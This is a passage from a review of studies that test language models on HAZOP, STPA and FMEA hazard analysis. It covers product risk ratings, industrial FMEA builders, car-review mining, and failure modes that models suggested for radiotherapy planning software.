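Some newer products use models to document HAZOP meetings. Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models* advertises a method in which a model turns the meeting transcript into documentation. The company reports a significant reduction in meeting time from its own case study. The engineers still find the hazards, so a good result would be little evidence that the model could fill in a worksheet itself.

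### Agents that design the plant and analyse it

In the most ambitious recent example, AI agents made the drawings as well as the HAZOP, which avoids the problem of reading old drawings. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes an open-source platform in which agents use engineering software and keep all their files in linked, machine-readable form. From a written task, the agents developed a preliminary design for a plant that makes ammonia from natural gas, including simulations, piping and instrumentation diagrams, a layout and a HAZOP. The design sessions cost $224 in model fees.

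The case shows that agents can produce a HAZOP as part of a larger design, but not that the HAZOP is any good. No independent engineer has reviewed the design, and Schweidtmann says that a HAZOP study "still needs a team".

The platform runs automatic checks for inconsistent or outdated files. When Schweidtmann planted faults in the design, the checks found the ones their rules covered and missed the rest. Such a check could confirm that a valve named in the HAZOP also appears on the drawing, which would catch one kind of fabricated entry, but it could not show whether closing the valve would prevent an explosion.

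Using agents for both the design and the HAZOP also risks shared mistakes. If the design agent wrongly treats a chemical as harmless at high temperature, an agent that reads the same files for the HAZOP may do the same. Human teams have this problem too, which is one reason companies bring in people who did not design the plant.

Simulation can test some entries without anyone's judgement. *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation* describes a tool from Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, that converts equipment failures into HAZOP deviations. The tool applies each failure to a copy of a process model, runs the simulation and records the pressures, temperatures and flows where available. If a row lists overpressure in a vessel as a consequence of a closed valve, the simulated pressure is evidence for or against that entry.

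The worksheet also records whether the simulation ran for each scenario, so a reviewer can separate calculated consequences from merely plausible ones. Equinor instructs users to credit only safeguards backed by valid evidence and performance standards. But the simulation covers only what its process model contains. For example, it would not reveal that an operator might open the wrong valve unless someone had included that action among the failures to test. The documentation describes how to use the tool but does not compare its worksheets with an expert team's.

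## How well do models write an FMEA table and rate the risks in it?

Filling in an FMEA table involves listing failure modes (such as "thermometer reads too low"), adding their causes and effects, and rating their severity, occurrence and detectability.

Listing failures takes different knowledge from rating them. Anyone who understands thermometers can suggest ways they go wrong, but an occurrence rating should reflect how often this type of thermometer has failed in similar heaters. A model might therefore give poor ratings to a good list of failures.

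### ChatGPT and six household products

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025), in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, had professionals rate a model's work on each of these tasks separately. In November 2023, they gave ChatGPT 3.5 the names of six products with a history of recalls: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, whiteboards and bath toys. For each product, they asked it to list the failure modes, turn them into an FMEA table, recommend ways to reduce the risks, and write guidance for designers, users and regulators. They supplied no drawings, failure records or rating scales.

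Thirteen product safety professionals, each with at least two years' experience, returned 24 assessments. Seven covered whiteboards, six fire extinguishers, five hammers, four dehumidifiers and two window blinds. Nobody assessed the bath toys. The reviewers used a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| What the reviewers rated | Mean | Rated good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes, completeness | 3.38 | 79% |
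| Failure modes, correctness | 3.25 | 71% |
| Ways to reduce risk, completeness | 3.13 | 71% |
| Ways to reduce risk, correctness | 3.25 | 71% |
| Severity numbers | 2.58 | 46% |
| Likelihood numbers | 2.35 | 30% |
| Detection numbers | 2.30 | 35% |
| Guidance for users | 3.13 | 67% |
| Guidance for designers | 2.71 | 54% |
| Guidance for regulators | 2.46 | 42% |

The reviewers thought ChatGPT was reasonably good at brainstorming and poor at rating risks. Many were surprised by how many failure modes it listed. They found the guidance generic, and one said the advice on hammers would make as much sense for a steak, a car or an airplane. Some suggestions were impractical, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping a fire extinguisher wherever people use whiteboard markers.

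The survey included no FMEA written by a person, so we don't know how the same reviewers would have scored a colleague's risk ratings. Their comments show that they knew they were reading AI output. Comparing tasks is more informative than looking at each score alone, because the same people rated every task.

Collier and colleagues also sorted 114 of ChatGPT's recommendations by type. They classed 63 (55%) as removing the hazard through design, 17 as adding a guard or protective equipment, and 34 as warnings or training. But in Lee and colleagues' HAZOP test, the models' recommendations leaned heavily towards procedures. The difference may come from the products, since a hammer has no operators to train or valves to inspect. Removing the hazard through design is the best category, but a recommendation in it can still be useless, such as "use high-quality materials".

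### Listing what can fail

One reviewer complained that ChatGPT had left out the fire extinguisher's pressure vessel, a critical part that needs regular inspection. But in a later comparison of several models, Collier and colleagues credited ChatGPT 3.5 with listing leaks, corrosion and explosion of the vessel. ChatGPT may have described these failures without naming the vessel as a component. If so, the reviewer and the researchers judged the same entries by different standards.

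For that comparison, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Together with ChatGPT 3.5, they found nine valid failure modes for whiteboards. ChatGPT 3.5 also listed marker fumes catching fire, which the researchers rejected. GPT-4 found eight of the nine, ChatGPT 3.5 and Perplexity five each, and Copilot four. However, GPT-4 left out some of the ratings for every valid failure mode it found for fire extinguishers and dehumidifiers.

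IBM researchers made a larger comparison with expert work in *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024). They set aside 72 FMEAs for testing from a private database of 714 that experts had written for industrial equipment. They asked three models, all now obsolete, for the first two parts of each document: the list of components and the "failure locations", the places on the equipment where something might fail.

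They tried each model with no example, with one random FMEA as an example, and with FMEAs of similar equipment. The table gives the scores with no example, followed by those with similar examples:

| Model | Components, recall | Components, precision | Failure locations, recall | Failure locations, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 8% → 57% | 14% → 55% | 3% → 45% | 14% → 59% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% → 48% | 8% → 42% | 23% → 56% | 27% → 60% |
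| Mixtral 8x7B (compressed) | 5% → 34% | 4% → 33% | 4% → 48% | 17% → 61% |

In Lynch and colleagues' study, Flan-UL2 found more than half of the components and Llama 2 found more than half of the failure locations, but no model did both. Their conclusion that models can correctly generate over half of an FMEA's key content is therefore a generous reading of the results. The models also received the experts' component descriptions before listing failure locations, so mistakes in the first step did not affect the second.

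"Key content" is narrow here too. The thermometer would count as a failure location, but "reads too low", the entry an engineer can act on, would not. The researchers did not test the later parts of the documents, which explain how and why each location degrades and what maintenance would prevent it. The test also did not involve severity, occurrence or detection ratings.

The scores also depend on how similar two entries had to be to count as a match, which the paper does not specify. Nobody reviewed the unmatched entries, so the 40% of Llama 2's failure locations that were missing from the expert lists could include both mistakes and useful additions. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) looked for such additions in a radiotherapy workflow.

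The similar examples helped by far the most. A random example raised Flan-UL2's recall of components only from 8% to 11%, so learning the format helped little. The model needed examples of what experts had written about comparable machines. This method suits a company with hundreds of old FMEAs, but it helps less with a new kind of product.

For equipment without a close match in the database, the IBM team used manuals. In *From Documents to Database*, Kabakci-Zorlu, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) asked Granite 3 8B, a small IBM model, for the failure locations of 12 types of equipment. They counted two entries as a match if a program rated their meanings at least 0.8 similar. Without documents, precision was 5% and recall 11%. Including an entire guide in the prompt raised them to 99% and 84%.

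However, the researchers had created the guides for the test and put the expected failure locations in them. Granite therefore had to find those locations in about 26 pages of text, some of it irrelevant, and it still missed about three of 21 on average. The result shows that a small model can extract failure locations from a document fairly well, but a real manual may not contain them.

### Causes, effects and evidence from real failures

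In the product survey, reviewers noticed that ChatGPT confused failure modes with their causes and effects. It listed a slippery grip as a failure mode of a hammer, but one reviewer pointed out that the failure is losing control of the hammer and a slippery grip is one possible cause. It also listed strangulation as a failure mode of window blinds, although strangulation is the resulting injury.

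This resembles the STPA mistake of calling a faulty thermometer a hazard, but in an FMEA it can also distort the ranking. If "slippery grip", "loss of control" and "hand injury" each get a row, one problem appears three times with three sets of ratings. A team working down from the highest score may then deal with the same problem repeatedly, or fix one row and assume the others are separate problems.

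One possible remedy is to give the model evidence of real failures. *Integrating large language models for improved failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (El Hassani, Masrour and colleagues, 2024) used car owners' online reviews. The team selected 100 reviews about doors, tyres, seats, wheels or windows from a collection of about 227,000. GPT-3.5 extracted the failure modes from each review and suggested their effects.

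Two researchers read the same reviews, agreed on the failure modes and scored GPT-3.5's answers from 0 to 2. GPT-3.5 earned 84% of the available points for failure modes, after the researchers excluded six reviews, and 85.5% for effects, after they excluded five. When one reviewer complained that two rear windows would not open, GPT-3.5 wrote only "window failure". That answer received half marks, although it left out the detail an engineer would need.

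The standard for effects was looser. GPT-3.5 suggested that water leaking in at the doors could damage the car's interior. The owner had not mentioned this, but the researchers gave the answer full marks because it was reasonable. The 85.5% therefore measures how plausible the effects were, not how many of the important effects the model found.

According to the abstract, the case study "demonstrates its efficiency and accuracy compared to manual FMEA". The experiment could not show that the model was more accurate than people, because the researchers used their own reading as the reference, which the model could at best match. They also did not publish how long the model or the people took. Extracting complaints from reviews is only part of an FMEA, which should also anticipate failures that no customer has yet experienced.

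The same team tested newer models in *AI driven FMEA* (2025). This time GPT-4o compared each model's failure modes with those of two experts and scored their similarity from 1 to 10:

| Model | Average similarity | Reviews scored 6 or higher | Reviews scored 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.35 | 91 of 100 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.07 | 87 of 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.13 | 80 of 100 | 11 |

These scores do not show how much the models had improved on GPT-3.5, because both the scale and the scorer had changed. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is also too small to mean much. The paper calls a score of 6 or more "substantial agreement", citing a well-known guide to kappa. That label doesn't apply here because GPT-4o's scores, unlike kappa, are not corrected for chance agreement.

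A low score did not always mean that the model was wrong. One owner wrote that the car "does not handle well on rain or snow". The experts recorded no failure mode but a model did, and its answer scored 1. The researchers later agreed with the model. GPT-4o also scored 1 when it missed a complaint that three child seats would not fit in the back row.

The size of the collection is the strongest reason to think a model would save time. Even after the team's filters, about 18,000 negative reviews that mentioned a car part remained, far more than most engineers would read. A model that extracts most complaints correctly could show which parts cause the most trouble, even if an engineer has to check the individual rows.

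*Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models* (Renu, 2025) tested whether official recall records make a model's answers more specific. Renu gave Microsoft Copilot the US road safety regulator's recall descriptions for child car seats and vehicle brake lights. These contained 262 distinct combinations of defect and consequence for the seats and 234 for the lights. Copilot then listed the ten most common defects, with failure modes, consequences, causes and a severity of low, medium or high. For comparison, Renu told it to ignore the data and answer again.

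The recall data made the answers more specific. For the child seats, Copilot listed "buckle engagement failure" and "excessive buckle release force" when it used the data, but only "defective chest clips" when it did not. It also wrote "tether webbing" instead of "strap". The true effect may be larger, because Copilot still had access to the uploaded file when Renu told it to ignore the data.

Specific answers can still be wrong, and Renu did not count how many were correct. Renu analysed the recalls by hand and found that Copilot had miscounted some defects because it failed to merge descriptions that differed only slightly. Such errors can change which defects rank in the top ten, and would affect an occurrence rating based on the counts. Copilot covered more components than Renu did, but in less depth, with one failure mode each. Recall records are also limited as a source for design work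 because they contain only defects that reached customers.

### Why are risk ratings harder to check than failure modes?

An engineer can check a failure mode by looking at the design. If the heater has a thermometer and limescale can make it read low, the entry is sound. To check an occurrence rating of 3, the engineer also needs the definition of a 3 and some record of past failures. A detection rating depends on the tests the factory or the owner will carry out.

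Severity is easier to judge than occurrence or detection because it depends largely on the effect. A serious scald is equally harmful whichever heater causes it. This may be why the reviewers of ChatGPT's tables rated its severity scores slightly better than its occurrence and detection scores. Collier and colleagues had given ChatGPT only product names, with no information about failure rates or factory tests. One reviewer noted that it rated nearly every hazard as likely and difficult to detect.

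El Hassani and colleagues had the same problem with the car reviews, which contained no data that could justify their models' ratings. They therefore did not score the ratings in either study, although several seemed consistent with what the owners had written.

Even expert ratings are an unreliable reference. At the British lung radiotherapy centre described earlier, individual ratings differed by more than five points for half of the failure modes. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), an assessment of the checks made for each proton therapy patient, treats its scores as a consensus of expert judgement, not as estimates of how often failures happen. It also warns against giving a failure mode the same standing as fully scored ones unless a majority of the experts could rate it meaningfully.

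In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) used general-purpose models to turn architectural diagrams into complete FMEA tables, including severity, occurrence and detectability scores. People validated the output, and the paper reports an accuracy of 70–90%. Badly designed diagrams made the output much less precise, and the models were unreliable at devising new ways to detect a failure.

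For risk ratings, the meaning of such a figure depends on how close a rating has to be to count as accurate. If each rating has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three ratings in a row of the table will be right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The validation method also matters, because experts who review a suggested 6 may accept it even though they would have chosen a 4 themselves.

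Some rating errors are visible without a reference to compare against. Two rows that end in the same injury should normally have the same severity, but ChatGPT gave different severities to different strangulation hazards. Younus and colleagues list inconsistent ratings among the limits of language models in FMEA generally.

Better prompts did not fix this in ChatGPT 3.5. When Collier and colleagues asked it to focus on safety hazards, it still produced some rows with "None" as both the hazard and the injury. It nevertheless rated these rows 3 to 6 for severity, 5 or 6 for likelihood and 7 or 8 for detection. Such a row would have an RPN of at least 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. The RPN could be as high as 6 × 6 × 8 = 288, which is well above the 189 for the thermometer that can scald someone.

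In another attempt, they asked ChatGPT for a key to the ratings, and it switched from a 10-point scale to a 5-point one. A middling failure might then score 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 in a table that uses the 5-point scale and 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 in one that uses the 10-point scale. A program could catch both problems by rejecting rows without an injury and setting the scale in advance.

### How small rating errors multiply

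Because the RPN is a product, errors in the three ratings compound. Suppose the heater also has a leaky inflow valve, which the team rates 4 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 5 for detection. A model then rates both failures and is never more than one point from the team:

| Failure | Team's ratings (S, O, D) | Team's RPN | Model's ratings (S, O, D) | Model's RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads too low | 9, 3, 7 | 189 | 8, 2, 6 | 96 |
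| Inflow valve leaks | 4, 6, 5 | 120 | 5, 7, 6 | 210 |

The thermometer's RPN has almost halved, the valve's has risen by 75%, and the leak now ranks above the scald. Most of the drop in the thermometer's RPN comes from the occurrence rating. Lowering a rating from 3 to 2 cuts the RPN by a third, while lowering one from 9 to 8 cuts it by only a ninth. A one-point error therefore changes the RPN proportionally more when the rating is low, as the occurrence rating is for rare but serious failures.

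With errors of up to two points, the thermometer's RPN could be anywhere from 7 × 1 × 5 = 35 to 10 × 5 × 9 = 450. The table shows the worst case for one-point errors, but errors will often partly cancel out. If each of the six ratings were independently and equally likely to be one point low, correct or one point high, the valve would rank above the thermometer about 15% of the time. That risk is modest for one pair of failures, but an FMEA with 50 rows contains 1,225 pairs, many with RPNs closer together than these two.

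Consistent errors do less harm to the ranking. If the model had rated everything one point too high, the thermometer would have scored 10 × 4 × 8 = 320 and the valve 210, so their order would have stayed the same. But far more rows would exceed a fixed threshold for action. If the team acted on every RPN above 200, for instance, it would have to address both failures instead of neither.

Multiplying the ratings is questionable even when every rating is right. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank failures but the steps between them have no fixed size. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so a product of such numbers has no clear meaning. The paper also questions treating a hazard as less severe because somebody can detect it.

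Giving more weight to severity, as carmakers' current guidance does, would reduce the effect of errors in the other two ratings but increase the effect of errors in severity. The model's severity rating of 8 for the thermometer is one point below the team's, enough to take the failure out of the 9-to-10 range that the older car industry manual singled out for attention.

Average error is therefore a poor way to score a model's risk ratings. In the example, the model is wrong by one point on every rating, whether it reverses the order of the two failures or keeps it. Researchers would learn more by comparing which failures should be acted on first under the model's ratings and under the experts', and by checking how many of the failures the experts rated most severe were rated too low by the model.

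## What hazards have models found that expert teams had missed?

Researchers need an expert analysis of the same system to show that a model has found something experts missed. In a study published in April 2026, Nair and colleagues used language models to look for further failure modes in the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that plans radiotherapy automatically. Expert teams had already analyzed the software twice using FMEA.

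### A planning tool that experts had analysed twice

A clinic uploads a patient's CT scan and an order giving the treatment site and prescribed dose. A staff member approves the scan, and a radiation oncologist must approve the order. The software then draws contours, which outline the areas to treat and the organs to spare, and designs the treatment beams. Before treatment, the clinic recalculates the dose in its own system and runs its usual quality assurance (QA) checks.

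The first FMEA covered one type of treatment for cervical cancer. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) listed 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes. Six physicists from four centres in South Africa and Botswana then compared the list with their local practice.

The second study, *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021), was much larger, with twenty 90-minute meetings of physicists, radiation therapists, software developers and others. The team identified 290 failure modes, of which 126 were specific to the software and the rest also occur in manual planning. They took corrective action on the 21 failure modes above their RPN threshold of 125.

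Nair and colleagues' team had three medical physicists, three software developers and some QA engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the tool. Each member chose one of four models: ChatGPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Microsoft's small phi4-reasoning or OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120B. All four date from 2025 or earlier.

The team members wrote their own prompts and guided their models through several rounds of questions. One gave the model the user manual, and others asked specifically about neural-network or data-handling errors. The results therefore come from experts working in dialogue with models, as described in the first section.

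### From 190 suggestions to 79

| Step | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Suggested by the four models together | 190 |
| Duplicates across models | −67 |
| Rejected as vague, implausible or outside the tool's workflow | −44 |
| Kept as new | 79 |

Merging the duplicates left 123 entries. The team kept 64% of them, but it could exclude an entry only by consensus, which favoured keeping them.

At least one rejected entry may have deserved more attention. The team labeled "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" not meaningful, its term for entries that were implausible or too vague to act on. But physicists in an earlier trial of the same software had said they were uncomfortable questioning its output.

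Nair and colleagues also write that they removed failure modes already identified in the earlier FMEAs, but 190 − 67 − 44 is exactly 79, so the count doesn't show these removals separately. They may have removed them before counting the 190 or included them among the duplicates, since four models are unlikely to have suggested none of the hundreds of failures the experts had listed.

Without that number, nobody can calculate the models' recall or make a capture-recapture estimate. The study shows that the models could add to the experts' work, but not whether they could have replaced any of it.

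About half of the 79 new failure modes (40) were software errors and 19 were operator errors. The rest included five equipment limitations and five problems with the tool's infrastructure. The stages with the most new failure modes were plan generation (15), uploading the scan (13) and contouring (13). The number of software errors may be high partly because half of the named specialists were software developers and some prompts asked for such errors.

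### Three gaps in responsibility

The team rated each new failure mode by consensus, and three exceeded the threshold of 125. All three concern who is supposed to check the software's work:

- **"QA step bypassed" (RPN 360).** A user assumes that the software has already done all the necessary checks, so nobody does them by hand. The software does run some automatic checks, but they are meant to flag possible errors for a person to review.
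- **"Responsibility silently deferred to others" (256).** Each person assumes that a colleague is validating the plan.
- **"No one designated to validate contours" (192).** The clinic never gives anyone the job of checking the outlines.

These findings are useful because a bad contour can pass through every later step if each person trusts the previous person's work. But they make up only 4% of the new entries, whereas at least 7% of the failure modes in the second expert FMEA exceeded the same threshold. The experts had probably found most of the serious problems first, although improvements to the software since then may also have lowered the later ratings.

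Nair and colleagues showed the ten highest-scoring failure modes to two groups of users in South Africa. Both groups accepted the three above as potential risks but said their own procedures guard against them, since physicists are responsible for QA and plan checks and oncologists do a final review. The groups agreed that staff could become complacent if nobody assigns these duties clearly, because they may believe "the RPA has already checked everything".

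They were less worried about people approving prescriptions without authority, because the software has well-defined roles and approval rights. They recognised that the software has difficulty with complex cases, particularly in the head and neck or after surgery, but thought reviewers would generally notice its errors. They also raised the practical concern that someone could accidentally export the wrong plan.

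This feedback is evidence that the failures are plausible, but not of how often they occur, since the users had not encountered most of them. It may also not be fully independent, because staff from two South African centres helped write the article.

### Had the experts really missed them?

Nair and colleagues counted a failure mode as new if it was not in the two earlier FMEAs. This definition leaves out a third source, a test that the tool's developers ran with clinicians. In that test, described in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) planted errors in mock cases and asked people to review and approve the cases.

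Four physicists checked contours. The first caught one of two planted errors. The developers then fixed a display bug and removed one of the errors. The other three physicists all missed the remaining error, a contour with missing slices. Several said contouring was not part of their clinical duties, and they did not feel comfortable questioning the software or the physicians' judgement.

The table compares the ten highest-scoring "new" failure modes with the closest findings in this earlier work:

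| Kind | New failure mode | RPN | Closest earlier finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | QA step bypassed | 360 | "Necessary physics QA not performed", in the second FMEA |
| Roles | Responsibility silently deferred to others | 256 | Physicists in the user test left contour quality to the physician |
| Roles | No one designated to validate contours | 192 | Physicists in the user test did not regard the check as their job |
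| Misuse | User permissions misconfigured | 90 | Approval by staff without the correct rights, in the first FMEA (RPN 180) |
| Misuse | Someone other than an oncologist accepts the prescription | 90 | The same entry in the first FMEA |
| Software | AI output biased for specific ethnic groups | 105 | Failure in automated contouring, in the second FMEA (RPN 270) |
| Software | Planning error with complex anatomy | 80 | Wrong answers about a patient's suitability, such as an artificial hip, in the first FMEA (RPN up to 180) |
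| Training | Procedures or training material not fully understood | 72 | A general recommendation to train users, in the first FMEA |
| Data handling | Clinic imports an older draft of the plan | 72 | No close match in the first FMEA's published tables |
| Data handling | Structure misinterpreted because its name differs | 70 | No close match in the first FMEA's published tables |

The two entries about misuse are the least clearly new. Kisling and colleagues had already listed approval of the order by someone without the correct rights, with "shared login/incorrect rights" as the cause and the same severity score of 9. Their article has been public since 2019, so a model could have learned this failure from it. There may be more overlaps, because the article prints only the highest-scoring and most severe of its 68 failure modes.

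It is less clear that "QA step bypassed" is a new hazard. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that it resembles an entry in the second FMEA, but argue that the cause is different. The cause in the earlier entry was automation bias, in which users trust the automated plan too much, while the cause in the new one is confusion about roles, in which users assume that the software or a colleague has done the checks. The distinction is weak, since a user who assumes that the software has caught every error is also trusting it too much. Kisling and colleagues had also warned about overreliance on automation, and rated the lack of a comprehensive review by the physician at 300.

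Still, a new cause can be worth a separate row. Kisling and colleagues scored causes individually because different causes of the same failure may need different safeguards. A clinic might respond to automation bias by training staff to be more sceptical, and to confused roles by naming one person who must sign off the checks. For the new entry, however, Nair and colleagues mainly recommend more training, on accountability. Nealon and colleagues had already responded to the second FMEA partly by improving training on how to review the automated output.

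The developers already knew about the other two role failures, although the FMEA had not listed them. Three years earlier, Nealon and colleagues had watched physicists approve faulty contours because the physicists did not regard the task as theirs. Nealon and colleagues concluded that this approval step could not serve as a check on contour quality, and that an oncologist must review the contours thoroughly before final approval. At least two researchers worked on both studies. The models may have helped the team turn a known weakness into explicit FMEA entries, which is useful but doesn't count as finding a hazard the team had missed.

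The software entries are more specific versions of known problems. "Failure in automated contouring" covers biased output in principle, but unlike the entry about ethnic groups, it would not prompt a clinic to check whether the contours are worse for particular groups of patients. The entry about ethnic groups is one of the more convincing additions because the South African users reported occasional bias and linked contouring errors to insufficient training of the AI on local data.

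Importing an old draft is another good candidate for a hazard the experts missed, and they may have left it out because of scope. The first FMEA ended when the physician approved the plan, and Kisling and colleagues noted that their QA programme did not cover failures during transfer to a clinic's own systems. Users were concerned about exporting the wrong plan, which suggests that such mix-ups matter in practice. Scope does not explain why the experts left out the entries about roles, because both teams had included human error.

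The failure to understand training material is so general that it could contribute to almost any mistake. A reviewer could count it as new or as already covered, depending on how specific an FMEA entry has to be.

### Ratings far above the experts'

The models also rated the 79 failure modes. The team had these ratings but did not look at them while agreeing its own, which should have limited their influence:

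| Average rating | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection (higher means harder to detect) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

On this severity scale, anything above 3 means at least an error in the planned dose, and 10 means the patient could die. The models therefore rated a typical failure as much more dangerous than the experts did. They also rated it as much more likely to go undetected, perhaps because they had less information about the checks a clinic performs after the software has finished.

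Part of the gap comes from how the team merged duplicates. When two models suggested the same failure with different RPNs, the team kept the higher one. This was cautious, but it raised the models' average by an unknown amount.

The order in which failures are ranked matters more than the average, and the models' agreement with the experts on order was close to chance. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53, which is roughly the probability that the models and the experts put a randomly chosen pair of failures in the same order. A random ranking would score 0.50. The article calls the result "only modest agreement", which overstates it. If the team had used the models' ranking to decide which failures to discuss first, it would have matched the experts' order little better than a random order would.

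The experts' own ranking also has a weakness. Misconfigured permissions, prescriptions accepted by the wrong person and misunderstood training each received a severity of 9, higher than any of the three failures above the threshold, but they ranked lower because the team expected staff to catch them easily. Under the older car industry rule described earlier, these severity-9 failures would all have required attention whatever their RPN.

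### Would the experts have found them without a model?

Nair and colleagues had no comparison group that looked for new failure modes without a model. The team members knew the tool well, and some had worked on the earlier FMEAs. If they had spent the same hours brainstorming, they would probably have added some entries themselves, as the second team did in the antibiotics comparison.

The same people also prompted the models and judged the output. Their experience made them good judges of whether a failure could happen, but they had set out to find new failures and knew that every candidate came from a model. Independent, blinded reviewers might have accepted fewer candidates.

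Even so, a second group of experts might not have searched as widely. The models often converged, producing 67 duplicates, but the remaining 79 entries range from file versions to ethnic bias. A model can produce such a list in minutes, and these experts found enough in it to justify more user training. The article does not report how many hours they spent on prompting and review, so readers cannot compare the time spent per useful entry with the time another meeting would take.

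### Other reports of missed hazards

Few other studies describe the supposedly missed hazards well enough for a reader to check them. One often-cited example is Xu's 2025 conference paper, *Enhancing FMEA with ChatGPT*. According to Younus and colleagues, Xu used structured prompts to have ChatGPT divide products such as electric scooters and car seats into parts and list how they could fail. ChatGPT identified some failure modes that human analysts had missed.

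Younus and colleagues' review does not name these failure modes or give their number. They could be dangers that no analyst had considered or ones that the original team had deliberately excluded. For instance, an FMEA of a car seat's motor might leave out a badly fitted child seat because another team was responsible for that hazard. The review recommends that experts keep control of validation and priorities, which fits the results from radiotherapy.

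Esposito and Palagiano (2024), in *Beyond Words*, used a better design for judging new findings, although they studied general risk analysis rather than HAZOP, STPA or FMEA. Two experts competed with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three other experts reviewed the human and machine analyses. The versions that could look up reference documents had the lowest fabrication rates and were the best at uncovering "hidden risks". The independent review makes this result more credible, but the abstract gives no examples of what the human competitors had overlooked.

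Some of the hazards that teams reportedly missed could have been outside the scope of their analysis. Clegg, Habli and McDermid found that models can include risks from outside a system's functional specification, the document that says what the system should do. For the water heater, a model might add that an installer could connect it to the wrong voltage. A team asked to analyse only the temperature controller would have been right to omit this, but the owner would still want someone to consider it. An organiser can separate such cases from real oversights by writing down the boundary of the analysis before the team or the model begins.

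The extra unsafe control actions in the emergency brake and electricity studies are hard to credit to ChatGPT, because experts reworked its answers in the most productive arrangement. Two smaller cases described earlier are easier to verify: the car owner's complaint about handling in rain and snow, and the link missing from the *STPA Handbook*'s radiation therapy example. Experts already knew of both dangers. The owner had described the first explicitly, and the second follows from the handbook's definition of the loss.

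## What hazards do models miss, and what do they make up?

A model's hazard list can leave out a danger that the system has, or include one that it doesn't have. Researchers rarely record why a model missed a hazard, but their examples suggest four likely causes. Each could affect an analysis of the water heater:

| Likely cause | What the model might miss |
|---|---|
| The description leaves out a fact | The thermometer sits beside the cold inlet and reads low |
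| The danger comes from a combination | The element is on while the inflow valve is closed. Each is normal alone, but together they keep heating the same water |
| The danger depends on local practice | The maintenance crew has disconnected the high-temperature alarm |
| The danger is a condition of the whole system | Water leaves the tank above 90 °C although no part has failed |

Much of the evidence comes from methods related to HAZOP, STPA and FMEA. One is HARA, the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers combine malfunctions with driving situations and rate the resulting dangers. Another is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work down to the events that could cause it. These methods need similar reasoning, but models' error rates on them may not carry over to HAZOP, STPA and FMEA.

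### Facts missing from the description

When a description lacks detail, a model has to fill the gaps from its training. In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to do a HARA of two car functions without describing either of them. ChatGPT gave suitable hazards for automatic emergency braking, which is well documented publicly, but its results were wrong for a newer function that steers around obstacles. Nouri and colleagues therefore question tests that use well-known systems with public analyses, such as the emergency brake in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*.

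In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) went on to build a series of prompts that took GPT-4 from a description of the steering function to a finished HARA. They asked the model why it had made each mistake, and the main cause it gave was wrong assumptions. A model's account of its own errors is weak evidence, but the same mistake usually did not recur after they used the explanation to improve the prompt.

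*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a tool the institute built to try to fill these gaps before the model lists any hazards. An engineer writes a short description, the model turns it into requirements for what the system should do, and the engineer corrects them. The model then proposes hazards, which the engineer also reviews.

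An abstract with almost the same title, SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, reports a test on a small example of people and robots working together in manufacturing. The workflow, which also retrieved passages from safety documents, produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert time than traditional workshops. But its list was less complete than the one experts produced alone. Neither account gives counts, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. An engineer is supposed to review the model's work at each stage, so the gap presumably remained despite that review.

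### Dangers that come from a combination

*Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* (Clegg, Habli and McDermid, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could work out how failures combine. The researchers configured it to build fault trees and ran it 15 to 20 times on each of four short system descriptions. In a fault tree, the event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

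One system supplied air to an aircraft cabin and needed both of its air-conditioning packs to work. The failure of either pack would therefore cause a problem, which calls for an OR gate. GPT-4 always chose AND at first, even though it correctly explained that both packs were needed. Clegg and colleagues suspect the word "BOTH" in the description caused the error.

This kind of error can make a system look far safer than it is. Suppose each pack fails independently on one flight in 1,000. The calculated failure rate for the supply is about one flight in 500 with the correct gate, but one in a million with the wrong one.

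GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with a gas leak system. It treated the failure of either sensor as enough to prevent detection, when both had to fail, so it overstated the danger. In its analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes, it never included the emergency brake as an extra layer of protection.

Correcting a tree typically took five to ten attempts. For a tank that could overfill, general requests to expand the analysis changed nothing, and GPT-4 improved the tree only after the researchers suggested a specific connection. But the new tree left out a push-button failure that the first tree had included. An engineer who checked only the requested correction could easily have missed the omission.

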